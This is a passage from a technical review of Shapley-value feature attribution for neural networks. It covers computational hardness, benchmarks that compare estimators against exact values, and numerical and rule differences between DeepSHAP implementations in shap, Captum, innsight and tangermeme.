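In the example, coalitions that contain $a$ have value 1 and the others have value 0, so $a$ receives 1 and $b$ receives 0. Adding an irrelevant input never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the input contributes zero in every order of arrival. Permutation sampling therefore gives it exactly zero, however few orders the user draws.

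The new scores are never negative and add up to 1, so they no longer show whether an input raised or lowered the output, or by how much. Checking sufficiency is difficult for a large network, since it means ruling out every possible counterexample. The researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of examples. It accepts a set of inputs as sufficient if no example in the sample has the same values for those inputs but a different output. If nobody else in the sample is exactly the applicant's age, age alone will pass this test, unless the user treats similar ages as equal.

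Létoffé and colleagues compared the input rankings from nuSHAP and shap on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and puts most weight on the top few inputs. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two rankings. Their conclusion fits a convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the average overlap rounded to zero, but not a decision tree for classifying irises, where it was 0.84. The programs estimate different quantities, so a low overlap does not show that either result is wrong.

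### When exact values are within reach

Additivity provides a short proof that exact Shapley values can be very hard to compute. Suppose that a network has $d$ binary inputs and outputs 1 if they satisfy some logical formula and 0 if they don't. If absent inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the value of the empty coalition is the fraction of all $2^d$ inputs that satisfy the formula. By additivity,

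$$v(\emptyset) = f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i$$

Anyone who could compute the attributions quickly could therefore also count the formula's solutions, which is the standard example of a #P-hard problem.

With a single baseline, $v(\emptyset)$ takes only one run of the network, so this argument no longer works. The problem is still hard, even for tiny networks. Let $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the weights $w_i$ and a threshold $q$ are positive whole numbers, and consider

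$$\text{ReLU}(s - q + 1) - \text{ReLU}(s - q)$$

This network outputs 1 if $s$ reaches $q$ and 0 otherwise. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, the network defines a weighted voting game, in which a coalition wins if its members together have at least $q$ votes. Létoffé and colleagues cite a proof that computing the Shapley values of such games is #P-complete, so two ReLU units are enough to make the computation intractable in the worst case.

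Shapley values for the same network are easy to compute if its weights are small. An algorithm can add one input at a time and count how many coalitions of each size have each total weight, without listing the coalitions. With 100 inputs and weights of at most 10, the total is at most 1,000, so the counts fit in a table of about 100,000 entries, even though there are $2^{100}$ coalitions.

What matters is therefore the structure of the network more than the number of inputs. Results up to 2026 give the following picture.

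| Model | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Linear model, marginal values | Immediate, from the coefficients and averages |
| Graph network with a linear output layer | Feasible if each node depends on few others (2025) |
| Binary decision trees and some related logical circuits | Polynomial time if every input combination is equally likely |
| Weighted vote with small whole-number weights | Fast, by counting coalitions |
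| Weighted vote with unrestricted weights | #P-complete |
| ReLU networks in general | Hard even with a single baseline (2025); bounding methods can avoid visiting every coalition in favourable cases (2026) |

Conditional Shapley values are also harder to compute than marginal ones. For a linear model, marginal attributions require only the average of each input, but conditional attributions require the expected values of the absent inputs given every combination of present ones.

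Scores that respect relevance can be even harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute them in polynomial time, even for the logical circuits in the table. As of 2026, Létoffé and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for their repaired scores, so nuSHAP also relies on sampling.

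## Tests where the right answer is known

If a network has few enough inputs, researchers can compute its exact Shapley values and measure each estimator's error against them. They can also generate data in which they choose the inputs that matter, then check whether an attribution method finds them. This second test comes closer to showing whether the attributions explain the network correctly, but only if the trained network has learned to use the chosen inputs.

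### Measuring the error

A common measure is the normalised squared error

$$\frac{\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2}$$

where $\phi$ stands for the exact attributions and $\hat\phi$ for the estimates. A perfect estimate scores 0, and giving every input zero scores 1. The square root of this measure is the relative error that Stiller and colleagues reported for OperatorSHAP.

In the worked example $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, the exact attributions are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP gives 4/3 and 2/3, an error of about 0.022. Permutation sampling has an error of 0.2 with one random order, and the error averages $0.2/m$ with $m$ independent orders. On average, nine orders are therefore as accurate as DeepSHAP, and more than nine are more accurate.

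Shapley values are harder to estimate when more inputs interact. For $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, with all inputs set to one and a baseline of zeros, a single order gives all the credit to one input. Its error is 2, which is larger than the error from giving every input zero credit. Using two independent orders gives an average error of 1, and pairing an order with its reverse gives an error of 0.5.

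Many benchmarks report a correlation with the exact values instead. Correlation does not measure the size of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten, or adding the same number to each, leaves the score unchanged. With only two inputs, any estimate that puts them in the right order, including DeepSHAP's 4/3 and 2/3, has a correlation of 1.

### Games with stored answers

The Python library *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes 2,042 games, each with at most 16 players, and the precomputed value of every coalition. One game might hold a network's outputs for a single photograph under every possible choice of hidden patches. Researchers can test a new estimator by reading these values from a file instead of running the network, and groups that use the same file have identical reference answers.

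Only 210 of the games, about one in ten, involve neural networks. Most of the others use decision trees or models built from them.

| Network | Players | Coalitions | Stand-in for absent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that predicts house prices | 8 columns | 256 | Marginal or conditional draws |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier | 14 superpixels | 16,384 | Grey |
| Vision transformer | 9 or 16 patches | 512 or 65,536 | Mask token |
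| Language model that rates film reviews | Up to 14 words | Up to 16,384 | Mask token |

Muschalik and colleagues ran all their estimators on 100 types of game and found that none was best overall. KernelSHAP and its close relatives were the most accurate for explaining single predictions, while permutation sampling ranked in the middle. For measuring the worth of training data, methods that group coalitions by size did best. The researchers attributed this difference to interactions among large groups of players, which made KernelSHAP less accurate and were more common in the training-data games than in the explanations of predictions.

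The library did not include estimators that use a network's internal structure. *BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) includes them, comparing DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, DASP and FastSHAP with KernelSHAP and sampling. By default, the network being explained has two hidden layers of 64 units and is trained on one of five tables with 6 to 23 columns. The benchmark measures how far the estimates are from the exact values, how well the rankings agree and how long the computation takes.

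In the example with six columns, the estimators designed for neural networks offered a better combination of accuracy and speed than KernelSHAP and sampling. However, six columns form only 64 coalitions, and KernelSHAP is exact if it uses them all. It therefore did poorly more because of the settings than the method, and we can infer little from the result about networks that are too large for exact calculation.

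BONES also converts errors to a scale on which the best estimator in the comparison scores 1 and the worst scores 0. An estimator can therefore score 1 and still be inaccurate, and adding a very bad estimator raises the scores of the ones in the middle. For its image networks, exact Shapley values are impractical to compute, so BONES measures error against an estimate from a regression like KernelSHAP's.

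### Larger networks and newer estimators

Work from 2026 has extended these tests to larger networks. The exact explainer in the shap library, which enumerates every coalition, ran out of memory above about a million coalitions on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. On the same card, the bounding algorithm of Boetius and colleagues found exact values for tabular networks with up to $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) coalitions, using 100 background cases. The largest of these networks took a median of 316 seconds.

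The number of players is a poor guide to whether exact Shapley values can be computed in practice. Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 superpixels, which form more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, for a network that reads handwritten digits. Their algorithm still found the exact values in 34 seconds, because it could show that the network's output was the same for large groups of coalitions. But for three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 columns, it could not even find tight bounds.

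Boetius and colleagues then used their exact values to compare estimators, with 100 runs on each of three datasets. On neural networks, Leverage SHAP had a smaller squared error than KernelSHAP, as Musco and Witter had found with tree models. TreeMSR, which fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values, was accurate on some networks but not others. Earlier tests on tree models had not revealed this weakness and may have favoured an estimator built from trees.

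In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison, testing seven estimators on 15 games of 13 to 111 players. They gave each estimator between 256 and 8,192 coalition values and repeated every test 30 times. Their own method, ShapleyOG, uses the values already computed to choose the next pair of coalitions to evaluate. The other six, including KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and permutation sampling, use sampling schemes fixed in advance.

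Averaged over the games, ShapleyOG had the smallest normalised squared error at every budget. It matched the accuracy of the runner-up, OddSHAP, with as few as half the coalition values. The table shows its average rank among the seven estimators on the four games that explain image or language networks. A rank of 1 means it was the most accurate in every run.

| Network | Players | Rank with 256 values | Rank with 1,024 values | Rank with 8,192 values | 8,192 as a share of all coalitions |
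|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, film reviews | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 14 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 12.5% |
| DINOv2 (another vision transformer) | 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 12.5% |

The last column shows a limit of all these tests. With 14 players, an exact answer takes only twice as many coalition values as an estimate that uses 8,192. Estimates are most useful for networks with hundreds of players, where enumeration is impossible. Muschalik and colleagues note that for more than 16 players, their reference values come from models with a convenient structure, such as decision trees. ShapleyOG's clear lead on most games with 64 or more players is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence for large neural networks.

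Choosing coalitions carefully also takes time. When each coalition value took a hundredth of a second to compute, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG. When each took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time. At the largest budget, ShapleyOG's own calculations took around a quarter of an hour on the larger games, about as long as 8,192 network runs of a tenth of a second each.

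Several newer estimators gain accuracy by modelling interactions. *PolySHAP* (2026), for example, adds terms for chosen groups of players to KernelSHAP's additive regression. Such gains depend on the test games, because paired permutation sampling is already exact when players interact at most two at a time. A benchmark made only of such games could not show any advantage over it.

In 2024, KernelSHAP was among the best choices for explaining a prediction, but it is now a reference point that several methods beat with the same number of coalition values. Its errors vary with the network, the input and the number of coalition values, so no single published figure gives its accuracy in general.

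### When the reference is an estimate

Amortized estimators such as FastSHAP are meant for inputs with many players, where researchers usually have to compare them with another estimate. For example, Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley against converged KernelSHAP values.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests an amortized estimator on two text classifiers. One predicts the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the other predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The reference values come from limited sampling. The estimator's rank correlation with them was 0.61 for the reviews and 0.42 for the sentence pairs, where training data were scarce.

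These figures combine the errors of the estimator with those of the reference. If the reference had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the exact values, even the exact values would score 0.7 on this test. A result of 0.42 could therefore come from a poor estimator, a noisy reference or both. Repeating the reference sampling and correlating the two sets of values would give an idea of how noisy the reference is.

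### XAI-Bench and conditional values

Conditional Shapley values can be exact only if the distribution of the data is known, so Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generated the data themselves. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, works as follows:

1. Draw inputs from a known distribution, usually a multivariate normal one in which every input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$.
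2. Label the examples with a known function and train a network on 1,000 of them.
3. For each test example and each coalition, work out the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, and average the network's output over it.
4. Put these averages into the Shapley formula, and calculate the correlation between the results and the attributions that a method produces.

The third step is possible because jointly normal inputs have a simple formula for their conditional distributions. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and the second has the value 2, the first has an expected value of 1 and a variance of 0.75. With five inputs, there are only 32 coalitions to average over.

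Liu and colleagues call the final correlation GT-Shapley, for "ground truth". They report it with four other scores. Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the change in output when each input is replaced on its own. For monotonicity, they add the inputs from most to least important and check how regularly the effects follow that order.

The table gives results for a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers. The labels came from

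$$\sin x_1 + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$$

rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A fifth input had no influence on the label, and the inputs had correlations of 0.5. SHAPR is a version of KernelSHAP by Aas and colleagues that aims at conditional values. MAPLE combines a local linear model with similar training examples, and breakDown adds the inputs in a single order, starting with the largest effect.

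| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |

GT-Shapley scores differ clearly between methods, but on monotonicity the methods score about the same as random numbers. breakDown has the best monotonicity and the worst GT-Shapley score. Liu and colleagues explain that the monotonicity test favors breakDown because the test adds inputs in much the same way that breakDown picks them.

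Their faithfulness formula also, oddly, uses the absolute size of each change in output but keeps the sign of the attribution. Suppose two inputs have equally strong effects in opposite directions, and a method correctly gives them 2 and −2. The method gets a lower score because the formula counts the second input as far less important than the first.

### Losing marks without making an error

SHAP estimates marginal values, while SHAPR estimates conditional ones. The reference values are conditional, so SHAP's score of 0.81 does not show that its estimation error is larger than SHAPR's.

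For example, a network has three inputs and outputs the first, so $f(a, b, c) = a$. The inputs follow XAI-Bench's normal distribution with correlations of 0.5, and the case to explain is (1, 2, 0).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal values | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact conditional values | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The conditional calculation gives credit to $b$ because the high value of $b$ suggests a high value of $a$. The correlation between the two rows is 0.69. A program that computed marginal values without error would therefore score 0.69 on this case, which is lower than SHAP's average in the table. SHAP's result is consistent with a large estimation error, a small one or none.

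A test with independent inputs ($\rho = 0$) would remove this difference and isolate the estimation error. Another solution is to use marginal reference values, which XAI-Bench can also compute.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, used XAI-Bench to test more methods on a three-layer perceptron. KernelSHAP had a GT-Shapley score of 0.901, DeepSHAP 0.821 and GradientSHAP (under the name "Expected IG") 0.814. KernelSHAP used a baseline of zeros, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP drew their background data from examples with a different label. The methods therefore estimated different quantities, and the gap between KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP reflects that difference as well as any error from DeepSHAP's linear approximation.

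A fair comparison would use the same background data for every method and for the reference. GradientSHAP would still not converge to the reference in general, because it estimates Aumann-Shapley values.

### Planted features and what the network learned

XAI-Bench computes its reference values from the trained network's outputs, not from the function that produced the labels. Inputs such as $x_5$ had no effect on the labels, but a network trained on 1,000 examples may have picked up a chance pattern and respond to them anyway. A method that gives $x_5$ a small nonzero attribution would then describe the network correctly.

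Other tests take the planted inputs themselves as the right answer, which assumes that the network uses them. This assumption can be false even if the network predicts perfectly. In the earlier example with duplicated inputs, an experimenter might generate the labels from $a$ while the network learned to use only $b$. A method that correctly attributed the predictions to $b$ would then fail the test.

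OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, includes synthetic data designed to avoid this. The examples form separate clusters, and each cluster has its own set of inputs that influence the label. The designers argue that the most accurate possible model for such data must rely on those inputs. A trained network only approximates that model, so the experimenter still has to change each planted input and check whether the output changes. The rest of OpenXAI consists of real data, with no planted inputs. Muschalik and colleagues count seven such tables with trained networks, seven attribution methods and eight measures for comparing them.

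Expert annotations are a weaker form of planted answer. Zhuo and Ge computed attributions for a network that classifies faults on silicon wafers, and checked whether they were highest inside the regions experts had marked. They measured this by the area under a curve, which is 0.5 for random attributions and 1 for a perfect match. DeepSHAP scored 0.863 and KernelSHAP 0.683. On ordinary photographs with the object marked, KernelSHAP scored higher, at 0.747 compared with 0.694 for DeepSHAP.

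The reversal is hard to interpret. KernelSHAP had to use superpixels and a black baseline, while DeepSHAP attributed each pixel separately and used real images as background data. The annotations also record where people see the fault or the object, so if the network recognises a boat partly by the water around it, a correct attribution will lie partly outside the marked region.

FunnyBirds, a 2023 benchmark, directly tests how a network uses each feature. Its images are computer-generated birds, so experimenters can redraw the same bird without its beak or wings and record how the network's output changes. If the network does not use the beak, the output stays the same and the beak's reference importance is zero.

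However, removing one part at a time does not give Shapley values. If the network can identify a species from either the beak or the wings alone, both have a reference importance of zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-input example. An exact Shapley method would disagree with this reference. Removing every combination of parts would give reference Shapley values, and with five parts that takes only 32 images.

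## Comparisons of open-source implementations

Two programs that implement the same method should give the same attributions for the same network, input and baseline. Comparing them does not require exact Shapley values, so it works for networks of any size. Agreement shows only that both programs follow the same procedure. Two correct implementations of DeepSHAP, for example, share its bias. If the attributions differ by more than rounding error, at least one program does something its users may not expect.

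Most of the evidence concerns DeepSHAP, which depends on a correct rule for every kind of non-linear layer.

### How the software replaces gradients

PyTorch, the deep-learning library that Captum is built on and shap also supports, computes gradients by going backwards through a network and multiplying by the slope of each layer. DeepSHAP needs the same backward sweep with different slopes. To change them, shap and Captum attach small functions called hooks to certain layers. In Captum, the procedure is:

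1. Join the input and the baseline into one batch and run the network on both.
2. At each layer with a hook, store the values that enter and leave it.
3. On the way back, replace the layer's gradient with the Rescale rule's multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta x$. If $\Delta x$ is smaller than $10^{-10}$, keep the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Multiply the result for each input by that input's difference from the baseline.

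Linear layers need no hook because their ordinary gradient already equals the multiplier. The software therefore keeps a list of non-linear layer types and hooks only those. If a non-linear layer is missing from the list, PyTorch can still compute its gradient, so the program finishes normally, but the attributions treat the layer as linear, with the slope it has at the input.

In the worked example $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the ReLU has a slope of 1 at the input. If the ReLU were missing from the list, $a$ would get an attribution of 2 and $b$ an attribution of 1, which add up to 3 although the output rises by only 2. If the input and baseline were swapped, the slope at the input would be 0, so both attributions would be 0 although the output would fall by 2.

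In both cases, the wrong total reveals the mistake. With the baseline (1, 0), however, the ReLU is active all the way from the baseline to the input, so the ordinary gradient and the total both happen to be correct. A correct total for one input and baseline therefore does not show that the software has a rule for every layer.

In implementations that use hooks, two versions of the same network can get different attributions if a ReLU is a layer object in one and a plain function call in the other. Hooks attach only to objects, so they miss the function call unless the software catches it in some other way.

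### The innsight comparison

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) compared their R package, innsight, with five Python packages, including Captum 0.6.0 and shap 0.44.0. Innsight builds a copy of the network from its own versions of the layers instead of using hooks, so it provides a partly independent check on Captum and shap.

Koenen and Wright generated 50 untrained networks with random weights for each of 32 small architectures, 1,600 in total, and explained 16 random inputs for each network. Some networks took ten numbers as input and had a hidden layer of 64 units. Others took a 32 × 32 pixel colour image and had a convolutional layer followed by max pooling, average pooling or no pooling. The activation function was either ReLU or tanh. DeepSHAP used 32 baselines. For each explanation, Koenen and Wright calculated the mean absolute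 difference between two packages' attributions, and they treated differences of up to $10^{-6}$ as rounding error.

innsight's DeepSHAP attributions largely matched Captum's but differed from shap's, which Koenen and Wright attribute mainly to max pooling. For DeepLIFT with a single baseline, a few differences reached $10^{-3}$. All those above the tolerance came from networks with tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. In single precision, for example, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1, so the difference that the Rescale rule needs is lost.

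#### Two rules for max pooling

In a max pooling window, the largest value can be in one position for the input and another for the baseline, so the software needs a rule for dividing the change in output between the two positions. Let $y$ be the largest value for the input and $y'$ the largest for the baseline.

According to Koenen and Wright, innsight and Captum use the input's maximum, $y$, and the baseline's maximum, $y'$, individually. Read literally, this rule credits $y$ to the position of the input's maximum and $-y'$ to the position of the baseline's. shap instead uses the cross maximum, $c = \max(y, y')$. It credits $c - y'$ to the position of the input's maximum and $y - c$ to the position of the baseline's, so one of the two always gets the whole change, $y - y'$.

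For a window with the values (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 2), the output rises from 2 to 3.

| Rule | Credit to the first value | Credit to the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual maxima | 3 | −2 |
| Cross maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All three rows sum to 1, so any of them would pass an additivity check. The cross maximum is closer to the exact values here, but it attributes nothing to the second value, even though changing that value before the first would lower the output.

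As of June 2026, Captum's source code also uses the cross maximum, so max pooling may no longer explain any difference between Captum and shap. Only a new comparison could show whether the two now agree.

#### Other differences between packages

Koenen and Wright also found differences between implementations of methods related to DeepSHAP. For Integrated Gradients, packages approximate an integral with a finite sum. The deeplift package uses the midpoint of each step, while innsight uses the endpoint. In the worked example, 20 steps give attributions of 1.3 and 0.65 with midpoints and 1.4 and 0.7 with endpoints, while the exact integral gives 4/3 and 2/3. More steps would bring the two packages' results closer together.

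For layer-wise relevance propagation, innvestigate treats constants in the network differently from other packages. For a single unit that computes $x - 0.25$ at $x = 1$, one version of the method gives $x$ a score of 0.75 in innsight and 1 in innvestigate. Koenen and Wright think innvestigate probably counts the negative constant among the positive contributions.

The networks in this comparison were small and contained no attention, recurrent or normalisation layers. They were also untrained, but this matters less because a program applies the same rule to a layer whatever its weights. The results are therefore good evidence about the arithmetic of common layers in the package versions tested, but not about modern architectures. Koenen and Wright left out GradientSHAP because two packages would draw different random points unless they used the same seed and the same order of calculations.

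innsight can also change the method without the user asking. It supports DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, but only if the activation directly follows a linear or convolutional layer. If a batch normalisation layer comes between them, innsight uses the Rescale rule for that activation instead.

### A missing rule in a DNA network

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how a missing rule can affect the explanation of a trained network. tangermeme is a toolkit for networks that analyse DNA, and the study is a public notebook by its developer, Jacob Schreiber, who was therefore comparing his own software with Captum.

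The convolutional network takes 2,114 letters of DNA as input and predicts the results of an experiment that measures where the protein GATA2 binds. DNA fragments in such an experiment pile up near the binding sites, and the network predicts their total number (the count) and how they are spread over 1,000 positions (the profile). Schreiber placed a strong binding motif, AGATAAG, in the middle of a random sequence, then made 20 baselines by shuffling the sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurred.

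#### The count

For the count, tangermeme and Captum gave identical attributions, with additivity errors of around $10^{-7}$ or less. But Captum at first reported errors between 2.3 and 3.8, because it calculated them after a correction that Schreiber had applied, when additivity no longer has to hold. The network has four inputs per position, one for each possible letter, and this standard correction accounts for the fact that adding one letter always removes another. According to Captum's documentation, the check is guaranteed only without custom functions such as this correction.

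Schreiber also could not calculate the error from Captum's attributions, because Captum had already averaged them over the baselines. He got around this by giving Captum 20 copies of the same baseline.

#### The profile

The profile consists of 1,000 scores, but an attribution method can explain only one number at a time. To get a single number, a custom layer multiplied each score by its softmax probability, and the network added up the results. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Neither program had a rule for the custom layer.

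tangermeme warned of additivity errors between 0.66 and 1.40. Captum gave the same attributions, but no warning about additivity.

Schreiber needed two attempts to register the layer in tangermeme, which means adding it to the list of non-linear layers. The Rescale rule pairs each value that leaves a layer with one that enters it, so the layer needs equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Schreiber first tried to register the whole calculation, which outputs a single number, and the program stopped with an error. Registering only the multiplication step worked, and the additivity errors fell below $10^{-6}$. Captum had no option for registering layers, so Schreiber edited a list inside the library, after which Captum's errors also fell to almost zero.

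The strong motif stood out both before and after the correction, although its attributions were much smaller afterwards. Schreiber then tried a weaker motif, GATAA, which stood out in the uncorrected attributions but disappeared in the corrected ones. The network's predictions support the corrected attributions, because the predicted profile had two clear peaks around the strong motif and hardly any pattern around the weak one. A biologist who saw only the uncorrected attributions could have concluded that the network predicts binding at the weak motif.

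In this case the incorrect attributions highlighted a plausible motif instead of looking like noise, which could have made them more convincing. The study cannot show how often a missing rule leads to a wrong conclusion, because it covers one network and two artificial sequences, and Schreiber compared the attributions by eye. Schreiber (2025) reports finding the same silent failure in many implementations of DeepSHAP.

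Registering the layer fixed the total but did not guarantee that it was divided correctly. The Rescale rule attributes each product's entire change to that product's own score, although the softmax probability in the product depends on all 1,000 scores. The agreement between the two programs is not independent evidence either, because tangermeme's version is based on Captum's, according to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*.

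### Rounding errors

Schreiber also measured how additivity errors depend on hardware and numerical precision. The table gives the range of errors over the 20 baselines for the sequence with the strong motif.

| Output | Hardware and precision | Additivity error |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Ordinary processor, single precision | 0 to $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Count | GPU, single precision | $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
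| Count | Either, double precision | 0 to $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Profile, layer not registered | Ordinary processor, single precision | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| Profile, layer registered | Ordinary processor, single precision | 0 to $7.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

A GPU splits a long sum into parts computed at the same time, and the order of additions affects rounding. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$. As a result, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, but $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Schreiber suspects that this is why the errors were larger on the GPU, but did not establish the exact cause. The attributions themselves did not differ systematically between the two kinds of hardware.

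Double precision keeps about sixteen digits and removed the difference, but the calculations can take considerably longer. When attributions do not add up, repeating the calculation in double precision helps identify the cause. An error that almost vanishes came from rounding, while one that stays about the same probably means a rule is missing. As a rough guide for single precision, tangermeme lists errors of $10^{-3}$ or less from rounding and routinely more than 0.01 from a missing rule.

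Implementations also differ in how they handle layer inputs that are very close to the baseline. tangermeme used the ordinary gradient when the input and baseline differed by less than $10^{-6}$, while Captum did so only below $10^{-10}$. Near 1, two different single-precision numbers are at least $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so Captum's threshold had an effect there only if the two values were exactly equal. When the difference fell between the two thresholds, Captum divided by it, even though it could be mostly rounding error.

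### What an additivity check can catch

The packages differ in what happens when a rule is missing and in whether the user finds out.

| Package | Non-linear layer without a rule | Additivity check |
|---|---|---|
| shap | Ordinary gradient, with a warning if the layer is a PyTorch object | On by default; stops with an error if the difference is too large |
| Captum | Ordinary gradient, without a warning | Returns the error only if the user asks for it |
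| tangermeme | Ordinary gradient, unless the user registers the layer | Automatic warning |
| innsight | Cannot convert the network | Plots show the sum of the attributions next to the target |

Users can switch off the additivity check in SHAP's DeepSHAP explainer by setting `check_additivity=False`. This removes the error message but does not change the attributions. In the worked example with a missing ReLU rule, the user would no longer learn that the total is one unit too high. Switching off the check is reasonable if a run in double precision has shown that the problem is rounding. Otherwise, it hides the only sign that a rule may be missing.

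The check can also miss large errors. According to tangermeme's *deep lift shap*, tangermeme warns by default when the error exceeds 0.001, whatever the scale of the output. If a network's output changes by only 0.0005 between the baseline and the input, all-zero attributions would pass. shap compares the total with the average over the background data, so an error of +0.5 for one background input can cancel an error of −0.5 for another. Captum and tangermeme prevent this cancellation by calculating a separate error for each baseline.

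The tolerance can also be wrong. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a fix in version 0.47.1 (March 2025) for overly tight tolerances in an additivity check. Frequent false alarms encourage people to switch a check off.

### Attention, normalisation and recurrent layers

Transformers and recurrent networks often multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An implementation that has no rule for products and uses the ordinary gradient counts their joint effect twice. For the product $ab$ with input (2, 3) and a zero baseline, it attributes 6 to each factor, a total of 12, although the output is only 6. The Shapley value of each factor is 3.

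SHAP describes its DeepSHAP explainer as using Shapley equations for products, divisions, softmax and maxima, but calls its PyTorch support preliminary. Its release notes from late 2023 to May 2026 list PyTorch layers added one at a time: the SELU activation function in May 2024, Identity in June 2025 and Flatten in October 2025. Identity and Flatten do not change any values, so the ordinary gradient was already correct for them. These notes list no new rules for attention or layer normalisation.

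Captum has changed more, and its source code as of June 2026 has rules for function calls as well as layer objects. The rules cover products, divisions, matrix multiplication, softmax, squares, exponentials, maxima and the common activation functions. The product rule is the exact two-player Shapley calculation, so $a$ and $b$ each get 3 for the product $ab$. The custom layer in Schreiber's study consists of a softmax and a product, so users should no longer need to register it with this version. The newest release in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* was 0.8.0 in February 2026, and an installed copy may be older than the published source code. Users can check whether their copy has the function-call rules by searching the installed file `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`, which handles those calls.

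The table shows how the June 2026 code treats the main building blocks of modern networks.

| Component | Treatment in Captum |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Needs no rule when the network is in evaluation mode, because it is then linear |
| Built-in layer normalisation | Ordinary gradient |
| Attention written as matrix products and a softmax | A rule for each step |
| Attention as a single combined operation | Ordinary gradient |
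| Built-in recurrent layers, such as LSTM and GRU | Internal steps are out of reach |
| Recurrent layers written out by the user | Rules for the usual activations and products |

Layer normalisation divides a set of values by their standard deviation, so it is not linear. If a programmer writes it out using squares, reciprocal square roots and products, Captum has a rule for each step. But Captum has no rule for an ordinary square root, so dividing by a square root instead of multiplying by its reciprocal can change the attributions without changing the network's output. Captum also has no rule for the built-in layer or function for SiLU, an activation function in many recent language models.

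At least one failure is visible, because Captum stops with an error if a network uses the same listed layer object more than once. The hook cannot store two sets of values. This affects recurrent layers that apply one tanh object at every time step and some versions of ResNet that reuse a ReLU. The user has to rewrite the network with a separate object for each use or, in the newer version, with function calls.

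#### Softmax as a layer and as a function

An implementation can have a rule for a component and still give inaccurate attributions. Suppose a network has two scores, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both, and we want to explain why the softmax probability of the first class rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.73. Applying the rules in Captum's code by hand gives the following attributions.

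| Calculation | Credit to $z_1$ | Credit to $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, softmax as a layer object | 0.23 | 0 |
| Captum, softmax as a function call | 0 | 0.23 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.42 | −0.19 |

The rule for layer objects treats each probability as if it depended only on its own score, so it ignores $z_2$. The rule for function calls first subtracts the larger score from both, a standard step that prevents very large numbers. The first score is then 0 for both the input and the baseline, so all the credit goes to the second. The second score's credit has the wrong sign, since raising $z_2$ lowers the probability of the first class. All three rows have the same total, so the additivity check cannot detect the problem.

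For the last layer of a classifier, users can avoid softmax by explaining the score instead of the probability, as innsight does by default. Softmax inside an attention layer is part of the calculation and cannot be left out. Users who apply DeepSHAP to transformers therefore need to compare its results with those of permutation sampling or KernelSHAP on at least a few inputs, using the same baselines.

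### Changes between versions and defaults

An update can change a script's results even when the calculation stays the same. Before version 0.45.0 (March 2024), for some networks with several outputs, shap returned a list with one set of attributions per output. It now returns a single array with the outputs in the last dimension. In an old script, `values[1]` selected the attributions of all examples for the second class. It now selects the attributions of the second example for all classes, and the script may still run without an error.

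Packages may also use only part of the background data a user supplies. Some parts of shap use only a sample of a large background set, and the library did not log a message when this happened until version 0.52.0 (May 2026). By default, innsight uses at most 100 background inputs for DeepSHAP. Two researchers who supply the same 10,000 examples to different packages can therefore estimate different quantities.

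The release notes also list mistakes in other explainers. Version 0.47.1 fixed incorrect attributions for missing data in tree models, and version 0.52.0 corrected how the permutation explainer calculates its number of evaluations. Readers therefore need the package version as well as the method name to reproduce published attributions.

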